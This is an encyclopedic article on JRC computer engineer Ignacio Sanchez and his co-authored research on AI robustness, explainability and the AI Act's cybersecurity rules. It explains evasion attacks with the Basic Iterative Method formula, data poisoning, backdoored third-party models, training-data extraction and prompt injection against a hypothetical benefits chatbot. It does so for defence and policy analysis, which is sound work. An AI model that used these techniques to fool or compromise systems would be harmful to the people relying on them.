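# Ignacio Sanchez: cybersecurity and AI work at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre

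## Ignacio Sanchez's career at the Joint Research Centre

Ignacio Sanchez is a computer engineer and European Commission official whose published work comes from the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's in-house science service. His early research was on privacy and passwords. Since about 2020 he has published mostly on the security of artificial intelligence, including how attackers can make an AI system fail and what European law should require of the people who build one. He usually publishes with others, and is best known for his reports and papers with a small group of JRC colleagues. Several of these publications cover the cybersecurity rules in the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence.

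The JRC's catalogue lists Sanchez as Jose Ignacio Sanchez Martin. A 2020 volume connects the two names. Its suggested citation includes "Sanchez I." among the editors, and its catalogue entry has Sanchez Martin in the same place. Ignacio Montiel Sánchez, of the Commission's defence department, is a different person.

### What the JRC does, and the law it helped with

In the EU, the Commission drafts laws, and the European Parliament and the Council (which represents the national governments) amend and adopt them. The JRC is part of the Commission but does not make policy. Ballario, Calza and colleagues (2026) describe its task as "independent, evidence-based science for policy". The JRC's reports are not binding and carry a standard disclaimer that their findings do not imply a Commission policy position.

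They still matter because an official writing a legal clause about, for example, the "robustness" of a neural network needs someone to explain what the word can mean there and whether engineers can achieve it. JRC scientists work in the same institution and can answer while the text can still be changed.

The JRC describes that help in its *Highlights Report 2024* (2025). AI Watch, a service for monitoring AI in Europe that the JRC and the Commission's digital department launched in 2018, helped to frame the first legislative proposal. JRC scientists then advised all three institutions during the negotiations, helped to define key terms, and later gave feedback on the draft technical standards. Brando Benifei, one of the two members who steered the act through Parliament, credited the JRC with "essential scientific grounding". The annual report's stated purpose is to celebrate achievements,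 so it is good evidence that the JRC took part but not that its advice changed any particular clause.

The Joint Research Centre (JRC) remained involved after the law passed. In October 2025 it released a collection of studies on how to evaluate general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks (Joint Research Centre, 2025). In July 2026 the European Commission tasked the JRC and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, with building a secure platform for testing AI in cybersecurity (*Commission presents EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence*).

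The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. The act aims to make AI in the EU safe, trustworthy and respectful of fundamental rights, with stricter requirements for riskier systems. Much of it concerns high-risk AI systems, such as hiring software, which must meet set requirements before anyone sells or uses them. The law firm A&O Shearman, in *Zooming in on AI #18*, describes high-risk systems as those posing significant risks to health, safety or fundamental rights in certain sectors or uses. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) explain in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that Article 15 contains the robustness and cybersecurity requirements for high-risk systems, while Article 55 deals with general-purpose AI models. Sanchez's work on the act is mainly about Article 15.

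The JRC wrote in early 2025 that the obligations would start to apply in August 2026. The Commission has since proposed to amend the act through a package known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, and *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) cites the Council's agreed negotiating position on it. Start dates in older documents may therefore be out of date.

### Early research: smart homes and passwords

The fullest description of Sanchez's background is a short speaker biography from the Computers, Privacy and Data Protection (CPDP) conference in Brussels. According to the biography, he has a doctorate and a master's degree in computer engineering and had worked in information security for more than 15 years. He was then in the JRC's Cyber and Digital Citizens' Security unit, where he led several lines of research on cybersecurity, privacy, data protection and the fight against cybercrime. The biography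 is undated, so it can't be used to work out when he started in information security.

The first firm date in his JRC career is 2014, when Sánchez, Satta and colleagues (2014), in *Privacy leakages in Smart Home wireless technologies*, presented an attack on the privacy of connected homes at a conference on security technology. Sanchez was the first of seven authors. The paper came from the JRC's Digital Citizen Security unit, which, judging by its name, was a forerunner of the unit in his biography.

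*Privacy leakages in Smart Home Wireless Technologies* dealt with Wi-Fi and DECT, the radio standard behind most cordless telephones. Both can encrypt what they transmit, but an eavesdropper within radio range can still detect that a message was sent, and usually its length, timing and direction. Traffic analysis draws inferences from this information. A web page loads as a sequence of pieces of different sizes, and the sequence differs from site to site. An attacker can record many visits to known sites, train a program to recognise the patterns, and then run that program on a stranger's encrypted traffic. The team used machine learning and pattern matching in this way to infer which websites a smart device was visiting, without breaking the encryption.

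The demonstration shows that the leak exists. It is harder to tell how much the leak would reveal about an ordinary household, because a program of this type can only recognise sites that resemble those in its training data, and people may visit any site. The paper is still of some interest because it deals with attackers using machine learning, while six years later Sanchez was writing about attacks on machine learning itself.

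His next confirmed project concerned password meters, the coloured bars that rate a password while a user types it. A crude meter checks for length, capitals and digits, so it approves "P@ssw0rd1", which any cracking program will try early. Galbally Herrero, Coisel and Sanchez Martin (2017) observed that no single measure of strength is best for every possible password, so they combined several. Some modules of their meter use heuristics, or rules of thumb about how a password is put together, and others use statistics about which strings people are likely to choose. The meter combines the separate scores into one, fast enough to give feedback in real time, in the hope that one module will correct another's mistakes.

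The test of the meter is the more instructive half of the work. In the companion paper, *A New Multimodal Approach for Password Strength Estimation. Part II* (2017), the team copied the routine of a real cracking session, which starts with cheap attacks and moves on to more advanced ones for the passwords that survive. This sorts passwords by how much effort it took to break them. If the meter works, passwords that fell to the cheap attacks should have low scores and those that held out longer should have higher ones, so the distributions of scores should differ from group to group. A standard way to put a number on such a difference, and the one that the team proposed, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

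$$D(P\|Q)=\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

Here $P(x)$ and $Q(x)$ are the fractions of passwords in the first and second groups that receive the score $x$. The value is zero when the meter's scores have the same distribution in both groups, and it grows as the two distributions differ more.

The team reported consistent results and released an application so the public could keep testing the meter. The design is limited because a cracking session is an offline attack, in which the attacker has already stolen a file of scrambled passwords and can guess as often as the hardware allows. Someone guessing at a bank's login page gets only a handful of tries, so a meter that ranks passwords well for offline attacks can rank them badly for online ones.

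### The 2020 cybersecurity report

In July 2020 the JRC published *Cybersecurity Our Digital Anchor*, a broad survey of the field, with Sanchez as one of eleven editors. The first-named editor, Igor Nai Fovino, had also co-authored the smart-home paper. The survey mainly argues for security by design, where protection is part of a product from the beginning. The editors observed that for forty years people had devised protections for new digital technology only after someone discovered its vulnerabilities. They thought attacks had become too damaging for this to continue.

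The volume also sets out a model of risk that is useful background for the later work on AI. In this model, risk requires someone with a motive to attack, a weakness to exploit, and harm if the attack succeeds. In theory, removing any one of these eliminates the risk. In practice, none can be removed entirely, because no computer system is perfectly secure and somebody will always have a motive. The editors conclude that assessors should assume some risk exists and estimate its size. Engineers then add protections until the remaining risk, called the "residual risk", is acceptable. They can deter attackers, repair weaknesses, or limit the damage. A weakness that nobody can repair can still be acceptable if engineers can reduce the other two components enough.

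AI takes up only a few pages. The authors pointed out that automated defences are old, with programs for detecting network intrusions going back to the 1990s, but they considered AI models vulnerable in a new way. Conventional software goes wrong because of errors in its code, while an AI model also depends on the data it learned from, which gives an attacker more places to interfere. In data poisoning, an attacker tampers with the training data so that the finished model misbehaves. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input, often imperceptibly, so that a sound model gets it wrong. The altered input is called an adversarial example. The authors considered the danger physical as well as digital, and mentioned self-driving cars. In the executive summary, which the JRC issued separately, Nai Fovino, Barry and colleagues (2020) called the injection of fake data "the new frontier for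 cyber attacks".

The survey's figures are less dependable. They come from other sources, often security companies, and do not always agree. The average cost of a data breach in 2018 appears as EUR 3.5 million on one page, EUR 3.6 million on another and EUR 3.27 million in a highlighted quotation. The argument about design does not depend on these figures, but the survey is not a good source to cite for them.

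### The move to AI, and the co-authors

The move to AI had begun a few months earlier, in January 2020, when Hamon, Junklewitz and Sanchez Martin (2020) published a technical report on robustness and explainability, two properties that the Commission wanted from trustworthy AI. Robustness is an AI system's ability to keep performing well despite errors, unusual inputs or changed conditions, and explainability is the degree to which people can learn, in terms they understand, why it gave a particular output. In September 2023 the Joint Research Centre published *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act* (2023), on what Article 15 would require in practice. It lists Sanchez, of Unit T.2, Cybersecurity and Digital Technologies, as its contact. A journal article on the difficulties of securing AI under regulation and a policy brief on technical standards followed in 2024.

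Ronan Hamon and Henrik Junklewitz are among the colleagues who recur in this work. Hamon is the first author of the January 2020 report and the 2024 journal article *Three Challenges to Secure AI Systems in the Context of AI Regulations*, the texts closest to research on machine learning. Junklewitz co-wrote both and was also an editor of the 2020 cybersecurity survey. He and Sanchez are the clearest link between the group's work on AI and the JRC's older work on conventional security.

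Josep Soler Garrido joined them on the journal article and is most closely associated with standards. He is the first author, with de Nigris and colleagues, of the 2024 policy brief *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*. Harmonised standards are European technical standards, written at the Commission's request, that show one way to meet a legal requirement. A company that follows them gains a presumption of conformity, which means its product is legally presumed to meet the requirements they cover.

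Sanchez brings the background in security. His name comes last on the January 2020 report and the journal article, and in many technical fields the last name listed is that of the senior person who supervised the work. Supervising the work would fit his CPDP biography and his role as contact for the 2023 report. However, the order of names is weak evidence, and conventions differ.

### His present role

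The newest dated document that mentions Sanchez appears to be the JRC's highlights report for 2024, completed in March 2025. It lists him, alongside Soler Garrido, among the JRC colleagues thanked for helping with its contents, but doesn't give his job title. The last document that names his unit is the September 2023 report. As of December 2026, the public evidence that he works at the JRC is 21 months old, and the evidence for his unit is more than three years old. He may well still work there, but the available documents don't confirm his current post.

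Sanchez was not the head of the unit in June 2026. *AI and Cybersecurity for a Trustworthy Digital Europe* (2026), the programme of a Joint Research Centre event in Brussels, lists Nai Fovino in that post. The event marked an agreement with Italy's National Research Council (CNR), which later reported that the event took place on 4 June (CNR, 2026). Sanchez is not on the programme, but little can be inferred from his absence because the JRC's speakers were its director-general, a director and the head of unit.

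### Reading a joint report as one person's view

Sanchez's name on a report is good evidence that he was willing to publicly endorse its argument, but not that he thought of the argument, wrote a particular sentence, or would have put it as strongly on his own. Joint texts are often compromises. The brief on standards has seven authors, and its catalogue record places only four of them at the JRC.

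The number of authors also affects how much a publication shows about Sanchez's own views. The JRC's catalogue credits the 2020 cybersecurity survey to 27 authors, so a line from its chapter on blockchain, for example, shows almost nothing about any one of them. The January 2020 report on AI has three authors, so each must have had a large share in it. A position that recurs in several publications by Hamon, Junklewitz and Sanchez can be treated more safely still as the group's belief. Even then, the accurate attribution is to "Sanchez and his co-authors", and the JRC's disclaimer means that their conclusions can't be read as Commission policy.

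## What Sanchez and his co-authors say about robust and explainable AI

The group's first full report on AI, *Robustness and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence* (Hamon, Junklewitz and Sanchez, 2020), appeared in January 2020, more than a year before the Commission proposed the AI Act. It compared what the public could reasonably expect of AI with what engineers could deliver, and found a wide gap. The report grew out of a chapter on cybersecurity in a 2018 JRC volume on AI, which lists both Junklewitz and Sanchez among its authors.

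It deals only with machine learning, where a program learns patterns from examples instead of following rules written by people. Such programs are very good at finding correlations, but the authors saw no strong guarantee that the correlations reflect real causes, and many of the attacks they describe exploit this.

### How attackers can make a model fail

Their worked example of an evasion attack starts with a photograph of a school bus. The target is Inception v3, a neural network that labels images, and it labels the bus correctly. The attacker then uses a technique called the Basic Iterative Method, which is roughly the training procedure in reverse. During training, an algorithm measures how wrong the model's answer is, as a number called the loss, and adjusts the model's internal weights to make the loss smaller. The attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the picture to make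 the loss larger. In its standard form, each step is:

$$x_{t+1}=\mathrm{clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\big(x_t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_t,y))\big)$$

Here $x$ is the original photograph, $x_t$ is the altered version after $t$ steps, $y$ is the correct label and $L$ is the loss. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ shows whether raising or lowering each pixel's value would increase the loss. The attacker changes every pixel by a small amount $\alpha$ in that direction. The clip operation then keeps each pixel within $\varepsilon$ of its original value, so the change is almost invisible. After enough steps, the model gives the bus a wrong label with high confidence. The authors had to amplify the alterations tenfold to show them in print.

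Calculating the gradient requires the model's weights, which a company can keep secret, but the authors did not expect this to help much. An attacker can send the model a limited number of well-chosen queries and train an approximate copy on the outputs. The copy needn't be exact, because adversarial examples made for one model often work on another. The attacker can also break into the computer where the weights are stored. By 2020 researchers had also made adversarial examples that still worked when the viewpoint or lighting changed, which matters for a camera on a moving car.

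Data poisoning happens earlier, while the model is learning. Some models retrain almost continuously on new data, and an attacker can feed them harmless-looking examples until the boundary between two categories shifts. An attacker can also supply the model itself. Training is expensive, so companies often reuse models trained by others, and a dishonest supplier can hide a backdoor in one to exploit later.

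An attacker may also want the training data. A model is meant to learn general patterns, but it can also memorise individual records. The report cites researchers who extracted credit card numbers from a language model built for autocompletion.

Models can also fail without being attacked. In 2018 a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software had classified her alternately as a vehicle and as an unknown static object, then as a bicycle 2.5 seconds before impact. It calculated that she was in the car's path only 1.2 seconds before impact, and the human operator took the wheel with 0.02 seconds left. The software was not designed to account for jaywalking pedestrians.

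### Defences and their limits

Engineers can filter training data to guard against poisoning, using either hand-written rules or a second AI system, although the authors thought very important cases might still need a human check. Engineers can guard against evasion by including known adversarial examples in the training. The authors warned that building in security this way was likely to reduce performance somewhat.

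They also doubted that any such defence would last. One defence, called distillation, makes a model's outputs less sensitive to small changes in the input. Other researchers broke it, and a later version resisted their attacks. The authors expected this race between attackers and defenders to continue, as it has for decades in ordinary cybersecurity.

Mathematical proof would end the race, at least for the property proved. In formal verification, an engineer tries to prove that a model $f$ gives the same answer for every input close to a given one:

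$$f(x')=f(x)\quad\text{for all } x' \text{ with } \|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon$$

Such a proof is fairly easy if the model consists of linear operations, but neural networks are highly non-linear, and in 2020 the available techniques did not scale to large ones. The proof also covers only the neighbourhood of inputs the engineer already has. The authors gave the example of a program that detects malicious software. Its owner would like a proof that it never passes a malicious file as harmless, but nobody has a formal definition of "malicious" or a complete collection of such files. The owner can therefore get a proof only about small variations on known samples.

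Differential privacy is the best-known protection for private training data. In deep learning, it adds random noise at each training step so that no single record has much influence on the result. This gives a probabilistic guarantee of privacy, but stronger privacy may make the model less accurate.

These findings cover research up to January 2020, so they don't show how well defences work in 2026. The history of distillation is still a reason for caution with newer defences, because a defence's good results mean little until capable attackers have tried to break it.

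### Transparency, interpretability and explanation

The report separates three levels of transparency. The first is implementation, where outsiders can see the model's operations and weights. At the second, they can also see how the developers produced the model, including the training data, settings and test results. The third is interpretability, where people understand why the model produces its outputs. Hamon and colleagues judged that AI systems in general did not reach the third level. For example, publishing every weight of a large neural network would do little to explain why it rejected a particular loan application.

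An interpretable output may still not be an explanation, because a certification body, an engineer and a patient need different things. A description that satisfies the engineer may be useless to the patient. In its 2022 paper on data protection, the group says that interpretability concerns the model, while explainability concerns the person who receives the explanation.

To make an AI system explainable, a developer can choose a model simple enough to read, such as a short decision tree, or build a complex one and add a separate method that probes it afterwards, known as a post-hoc explanation. In the report, Sanchez and his co-authors took no firm position on whether simple models can be accurate enough. They cited the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues for using simple models in high-stakes decisions, and noted that for some tasks the most accurate models are usually complex.

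Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed a post-hoc method that does not require access to the model's internals. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, they suggested telling people what would have had to be different for them to get another result, so that the explanation could help them act. The JRC report gives the example of a student who is refused a scholarship and learns that an average mark above 14, instead of 12.6, would have been enough. Another of its sample explanations includes the condition that the class average in physics should have been below 11, which may describe the model correctly but is not something an applicant can change.

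### The proposals to regulators

The report ends with four proposals, which the authors offered as a first step.

The first is based on a requirement in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Before an organisation processes personal data in a risky way, it has to carry out a data protection impact assessment, which describes the processing, estimates the risks to people and sets out safeguards. The authors wanted a similar assessment for any automated system that could harm people's interests or rights, even if it handles no personal data. This would include machines that steer themselves through public spaces. In critical settings with no safe technical solution, they wanted a human to make the final decision.

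They also proposed standard robustness tests adapted to the context of use, since the threats depend on the type of model, its training data and its task. Testers would try unusual cases and use data from outside the training process, an approach drawn from medical research, where proper validation uses data from another time and place. The authors added that a model that keeps learning may behave very differently after a few updates, so its certificate might need an expiry date.

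The third proposal was a public catalogue of known weaknesses and their remedies. The authors observed that many machine learning specialists come from statistics and don't know standard security practice.

The last was explainability by design, which meant that developers would plan from the beginning how a system will explain its decisions, particularly if it uses personal data or could affect fundamental rights. The authors overstated what this could achieve, though their later work is more careful. They wrote that a sound explanation guarantees that the model's correlations are causal, yet elsewhere in the same report they warned that most explanation methods are themselves statistical and can be wrong.

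### A COVID-19 diagnosis without a doctor

That later work examines whether explanations can meet the requirements of data protection law. In *Bridging the gap between AI and explainability in the GDPR*, Hamon, Junklewitz and colleagues (2022) studied the cases of credit scoring and COVID-19 diagnosis. Tilburg University's catalogue lists Sanchez as the third of five authors, alongside Gianclaudio Malgieri and Paul de Hert. The COVID-19 case first appeared in the group's preliminary analysis, *Impossible Explanations?* (2021).

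In this hypothetical case, a patient with symptoms arrives at an emergency ward during a severe local outbreak. Blood tests point to a possible infection. A doctor would normally decide whether to admit the patient to intermediate care, but no doctor is free for several hours. The patient can instead let an automated system decide from a chest X-ray.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A diagnosis that determines access to care would qualify. The exceptions include the patient's explicit consent and authorisation by law. Even when an exception applies, the patient can ask for human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. Articles 13 to 15 add a right to meaningful information about the logic involved. Recital 71, part of the law's explanatory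 preamble, mentions a right to an explanation of the individual decision.

Lawyers disagree about that last right. Wachter and her co-authors argued that the GDPR contains no legally binding right to explanation. The 2022 paper avoids some of the dispute by starting from the other safeguards, since a reviewer can't correct a decision unless they can assess it, and a patient can hardly contest one without knowing its basis. The authors also adopted a scale on which riskier decisions call for more specific explanations, and this diagnosis falls near the top.

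To see what a model could supply, the team trained one with a standard neural network design, ResNet-50, to estimate the probability of COVID-19 from a patient's chest X-ray. It classified 99% of images it had not seen correctly and detected 85% of the infections.

The two figures can both be right only if infections were rare in the test data. If a fraction $p$ of the images came from infected patients, the missed infections alone make up $0.15p$ of all cases. Total errors were 1%, so $p$ can't have been much above 7%. On a ward during an outbreak, the fraction would be far higher. If half the patients were infected, the same detection rate would limit overall accuracy to 92.5%. A patient who hears "99% accurate" and receives a negative result would therefore be too reassured, even before anyone tries to explain the individual decision.

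A common method for that is a heat map, which colours the parts of the X-ray that most influenced the result but doesn't show why they suggest COVID-19. The authors concluded that current machine learning techniques, and deep learning in particular, could not draw clear causal links between the input and the decision. In a study that Applied Radiology described in *Approach to Demystifying Black Box AI Needs More Work*, heat maps also did consistently worse than human radiologists at locating disease in X-rays. When a map highlights the wrong area, a patient can't tell whether the map or the model is at fault. The authors added that a good explanation can still fail if the person is too ill or distracted to take it in.

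This seemed to leave regulators with a bad choice between banning advanced systems because nobody can explain them and tolerating systems that break the law's transparency rules. Where the best available explanation falls short, the authors instead wanted the hospital to justify the system by other means, starting with an impact assessment and publishing at least parts of it. The hospital could check the training data for bias, monitor wrong diagnoses across patient groups, and send cases from any group at high risk of error to a human, all without knowing how the system works internally. The authors thought high performance in a life-saving application might justify some loss of legibility. They also had a security reason not to demand full disclosure, since technical details that help an auditor can help an attacker.

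The proposal is practical, but it replaces one kind of protection with another. An impact assessment deals with risks across many patients, while Article 22 protects an individual patient who thinks the machine got her case wrong. Knowing that the error rate is acceptable doesn't help her much to contest the decision. The authors partly accepted this, as they wanted the additional tools to complement explanations, not replace them.

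### Explanation since 2022

For credit scoring, the conflict between accuracy and interpretability now looks less severe. *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) used a complex model to find which features mattered most in loan data from Lending Club, an American lender, and then trained a transparent model on those alone. The transparent model performed comparably to the complex one with only 10 features, a reduction of 88.5%. This supports Rudin's side of the argument, at least for data of this kind. Loan applications consist of named items such as income and debt, so the result doesn't carry over to the COVID-19 X-rays, whose individual pixels have no meaning of their own.

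The law has meanwhile moved towards requiring more explanation. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22. Mike (2026), in *Another View on Article 22 GDPR*, treats the article as a prohibition in principle and considers explainable AI essential for meeting its transparency obligations. If Mike is right and the group's technical conclusion still holds for complex models, it is now harder to avoid choosing between banning those models and tolerating them.

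The AI Act may help somewhat. Tech Policy Press' *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decisionmaking in Europe's GDPR* quotes its Article 86, which gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. A hospital could plausibly describe both without accounting for every pixel. But neither law sets a test for whether an explanation is faithful to the model, so a person could receive one that is clear but wrong. Lawyers still discuss explainability by design, and Loredan (2026) cites the group's 2022 paper in *The Legal Architecture of Explainability by Design*.

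### Automated vehicles

*Toward explainable, robust and fair AI in automated and autonomous vehicles* (Kriston, Hamon and colleagues, 2023) reports on a two-day online workshop that Sanchez's cybersecurity unit and two other JRC units held in March 2022. Sanchez was one of the report's six authors. The workshop had 14 talks, including one on "phantom" attacks that fool driver-assistance systems for a split second. Because the report records expert discussion, it is better evidence of what testers lacked than of how often vehicles fail.

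Inspectors were testing these vehicles as black boxes, in a limited number of traffic and cybersecurity scenarios, and had no scientifically sound way to audit the AI's decisions. The experts pointed out that situations that are hard for human drivers may be easy for the software, and vice versa, so a test built around human difficulties can mislead. A car might also pass for the wrong reason. If it brakes in front of a test dummy, the inspector needs to know whether it recognised the dummy as a pedestrian or reacted to something artificial about the test track. An explanation would help the inspector judge whether the result will hold on a real road, though the passenger may never need to see it.

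The report also lists work still to do. Testers needed an agreed vocabulary for acceptable explanations, and a way to judge readiness for certification against each type of attack and natural disturbance. Standard dummies lacked the features of different social groups, and there was too little data to assess whether the vehicles were equally safe for everyone. The experts disagreed about what a correct decision would be, since a car sometimes has to break a traffic rule to avoid an accident and regulation at the time did not allow for this. Testers also still had to work out how to fit tests of individual AI components into the testing of the whole vehicle.

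## The case for securing the whole AI system

In 2020 Sanchez and his co-authors doubted that any defence for a neural network would last. A year later the Commission proposed a law that would require high-risk AI systems to withstand attacks. The group tried to reconcile their doubt with this requirement in *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act*, the Joint Research Centre's September 2023 report on Article 15. They argued that a product can meet the cybersecurity requirement even if an attacker can fool its AI model, as long as other protections reduce the risk enough.

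The argument rests on four principles. The legal requirement applies to the AI system, not directly to the model. The provider, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, must carry out a security risk assessment to comply. The provider must also combine ordinary security controls with AI-specific ones throughout the system's life. The available methods for securing models have limits.

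### The system and its model

An AI model turns inputs into outputs. An AI system is the complete product, which also includes interfaces, sensors, databases and other software. Sanchez and his co-authors wrote that models "do not constitute AI systems on their own", so the cybersecurity requirement does not apply to them directly.

A model that mislabels the altered school bus photograph from the group's 2020 report has failed, but a vehicle that uses the model may still be safe. If the vehicle also has radar, and brakes for any large object that its camera or radar detects, the attacker gains little. Conversely, an attacker who gets into a hiring system's database can change applicants' results there, however well the developers protected the model.

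The law's wording supports reading the cybersecurity duty as covering the whole AI system. The final text, on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, applies the duty to "high-risk AI systems" and mentions models only when it describes attacks and flaws. The act's preamble, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, says that attackers may target training data and trained models, but also the system's other digital assets or the underlying computing infrastructure. It says providers should take that infrastructure into account.

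### Deciding what to protect

The risk assessment works at two levels. The provider first considers what harm the whole system could do to health, safety or fundamental rights, as Article 9 of the act already requires. The security assessment then identifies who could cause such harm by attacking the system, and through which component. This turns a general legal demand for "appropriate" cybersecurity into specific requirements for a database, a login page or a model.

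Sanchez and his co-authors gave the example of a system that trained staff run locally, with inputs that no attacker controls. Its model may be as easy to fool as the one that mislabelled the bus. But an evasion attack only works if the attacker can get an altered input to the model, and no outsider can do that here. The provider may therefore have little need to make the model itself resistant to adversarial examples. The JRC's 2020 cybersecurity survey had taken the same approach to risk.

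An invented example at the other extreme is a chatbot that a public authority uses to decide who qualifies for benefits, and that anyone on the internet can access. Users choose the inputs, so any of them could try prompt injection, which means writing text that the model wrongly treats as instructions from its operator. The table compares the controls the two systems would plausibly need.

| | Local system run by trained staff | Public benefits chatbot |
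|---|---|---|
| Source of inputs | Staff, using equipment they control | Anyone online |
| Main threats | Poisoned training data, tampered updates, a dishonest employee | The same, plus prompt injection and repeated queries to extract personal data |
| Controls around the model | Restricted access to the room and network, individual accounts, activity logs, verified software updates | The same protections for the servers, plus limits on queries, filters on inputs and outputs, minimal access to records, human review of decisions |
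| Controls on the model | Checks on training data and on models bought from suppliers | The same checks, plus training against known attacks and new attack tests after each update |

The local system is safe only while the assumptions behind its assessment hold. If a hospital assesses a diagnostic system for scans from its own machines and later lets patients upload scans from home, an attacker can control the inputs, and the assessment is out of date even though the model hasn't changed. Even before that change, the assumption that no attacker controls the inputs holds only if the hospital's network is secure, so the model's safety depends on maintaining ordinary security controls.

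### Several layers of protection

This dependence is one reason the paper calls for providers to combine proven cybersecurity practices with AI-specific controls. The strategy is security-in-depth, which uses several layers of protection so that one weak component does not expose the whole system.

A simple calculation shows what the layers can achieve. Suppose that an attack on the benefits chatbot succeeds only if it passes an input filter, fools the model and escapes a human reviewer. Let $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$ be the probabilities that the attack beats each layer. If the layers fail independently, the probability of success is:

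$$P(\text{success})=p_1\,p_2\,p_3$$

With made-up values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.2, this is 0.01, or one attack in a hundred, even though the model fails half the time. But attackers choose their inputs, and they will look for ones that beat all the layers together. Without independence, the provider can conclude only that:

$$P(\text{success})\le\min(p_1,p_2,p_3)$$

That limit is 0.1 here, ten times higher. Security-in-depth is therefore most convincing when the layers fail for different reasons. A second language model that checks the first may fail on the same trick, whereas a rule that the chatbot can never change a bank account number does not depend on anyone recognising the trick.

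The 2023 report also called for continuous security work, because providers retrain models, attackers find new methods, and people may start to use a system differently. In 2020 the group had suggested that certificates for models that keep learning might need an expiry date. The later report extended that concern to the whole product, whose ordinary software also needs updates.

### When the protections are not enough

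In the Joint Research Centre report, Sanchez and his co-authors conceded that some high-risk products built on the newest kinds of AI might be unable to comply. They did not claim that surrounding controls could make up for every weakness in a model, which would have excused almost any insecure model.

The benefits chatbot shows how this could happen. People use it because it can understand whatever they type, but this also gives attackers a huge range of inputs to try. The authority could accept only answers to fixed questions, or have an official make every decision, but either change would make it a different product. If the remaining risk is too high, the provider can't lawfully sell the chatbot for that purpose. It could instead use an older, better understood technique, or limit the chatbot to general information.

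The final law leaves providers some room to dispute this. Article 8 requires compliance to take account of the "generally acknowledged state of the art", a phrase missing from the 2021 version of that article. A provider could argue that it has used the best available defences and that the law can't require more. However, the cybersecurity paragraph of Article 15 says that high-risk systems "shall be resilient" against attacks, while the paragraph on errors and faults requires only that they be "as resilient as possible". This difference supports the paper's argument that the best available protection can still be insufficient, though courts have yet to settle the point.

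### Three challenges for security assessors

In *Three Challenges to Secure AI Systems in the Context of AI Regulations*, a 2024 article in IEEE Access, Hamon and colleagues reviewed existing AI security practices and looked for gaps in conformity assessment, the check that a product meets its legal requirements. They found no established cybersecurity practices tailored to AI systems.

AI technologies are diverse and complex, so a test designed for one type may mean little for another. The act covers small statistical models as well as very large neural networks, and a product may combine several. With photographs, a tester can limit how far each pixel may change and then search for alterations within that limit. Text has no equally simple measure, because changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. In its 2023 report, the group suggests starting with the design of the particular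 system and then choosing the tests.

Assessors also struggle to estimate AI-specific risks. In ordinary cybersecurity, they can often look up a known flaw and its severity, then check whether a product contains the affected software version. A model's vulnerability to adversarial examples usually comes from what the model learned rather than from a particular line of code, so there may be no patch, and retraining may move the weakness elsewhere. The two-level assessment helps because it focuses assessors on what an attacker could reach and what damage would follow, which are often easier to establish than how many adversarial examples a model has.

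The remaining challenge is to make AI systems secure by design. Engineers of conventional software can specify what each part of a program should do and check that it does so, but nobody writes such a specification for the individual weights of a neural network. Designers can still control where the training data comes from, what the model may connect to, and what happens when it gives a wrong answer. The 2023 principle of combining controls amounts to designing the rest of the product on the assumption that the model will sometimes fail.

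Hamon and colleagues called for more research, cooperation between sectors, and continued work to keep legal requirements in line with what the technology can do. These are sensible requests, but assessors have a difficult job in the meantime. Two laboratories can compare a model's accuracy under a standard attack as a single number, but judging the security of a whole system involves many controls, and competent assessors may disagree. For most of the uses listed in the act's Annex III, such as hiring, Article 43 lets the provider carry out the conformity assessment itself, so an overly optimistic judgement could go unchallenged for some time.

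### How the final law differs from the proposal

The 2023 report analysed the Commission's 2021 proposal, but the Parliament and Council changed Article 15 before adopting the law. The proposal called for measures to "prevent and control for" attacks on AI-specific weaknesses. The final text, as the European Commission gives it, says providers must also detect, respond to and resolve these attacks where appropriate. They can do this only after an attack has begun, often long after the sale, so the new wording strengthens the case for continuous protection.

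The proposal listed data poisoning and adversarial examples. The final version also lists model poisoning, where an attacker tampers with a pre-trained component, and attacks on confidentiality. Sanchez and his co-authors had described both added threats in 2020, but other researchers had warned of them too, so this doesn't show that his group caused the change.

The longer list covers models more fully, but it keeps the qualifier "where appropriate". A provider still needs a risk assessment to decide which measures are appropriate, so the 2023 argument applies almost unchanged to the final Article 15.

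This argument applies less neatly to Article 55, which had no equivalent in the 2021 proposal. It covers general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, meaning models whose capabilities could cause serious harm across the EU. The article, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*, requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. According to the European Commission's *Recital 114*, this duty applies whether the provider supplies the model alone or inside a product. Providers must also evaluate these models, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

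So the cybersecurity duty falls on the system under Article 15, but not throughout the act, partly because the threats differ. With a high-risk system, the worry is mainly that an attacker will change its decisions, whereas someone attacking a very capable general-purpose model may want to steal the weights and use the model elsewhere, without the provider's safeguards. Controls around the original product can't prevent misuse after a theft, but they can help prevent the theft, and a provider protects its weights largely with ordinary measures such as secure servers and restricted access. Article 55 therefore departs from the group's legal principle but relies on much of the same engineering.

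The duty on models also took effect first, on 2 August 2025 according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, more than two years before the earliest date in the site's *Article 15*. A company that builds a high-risk system on someone else's model will eventually have to meet Article 15 for the whole product, although it may be unable to inspect how the supplier trained the model. It will depend on the supplier's documentation, its own tests and whatever controls it can put around the model.

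### The objections of Nolte and colleagues

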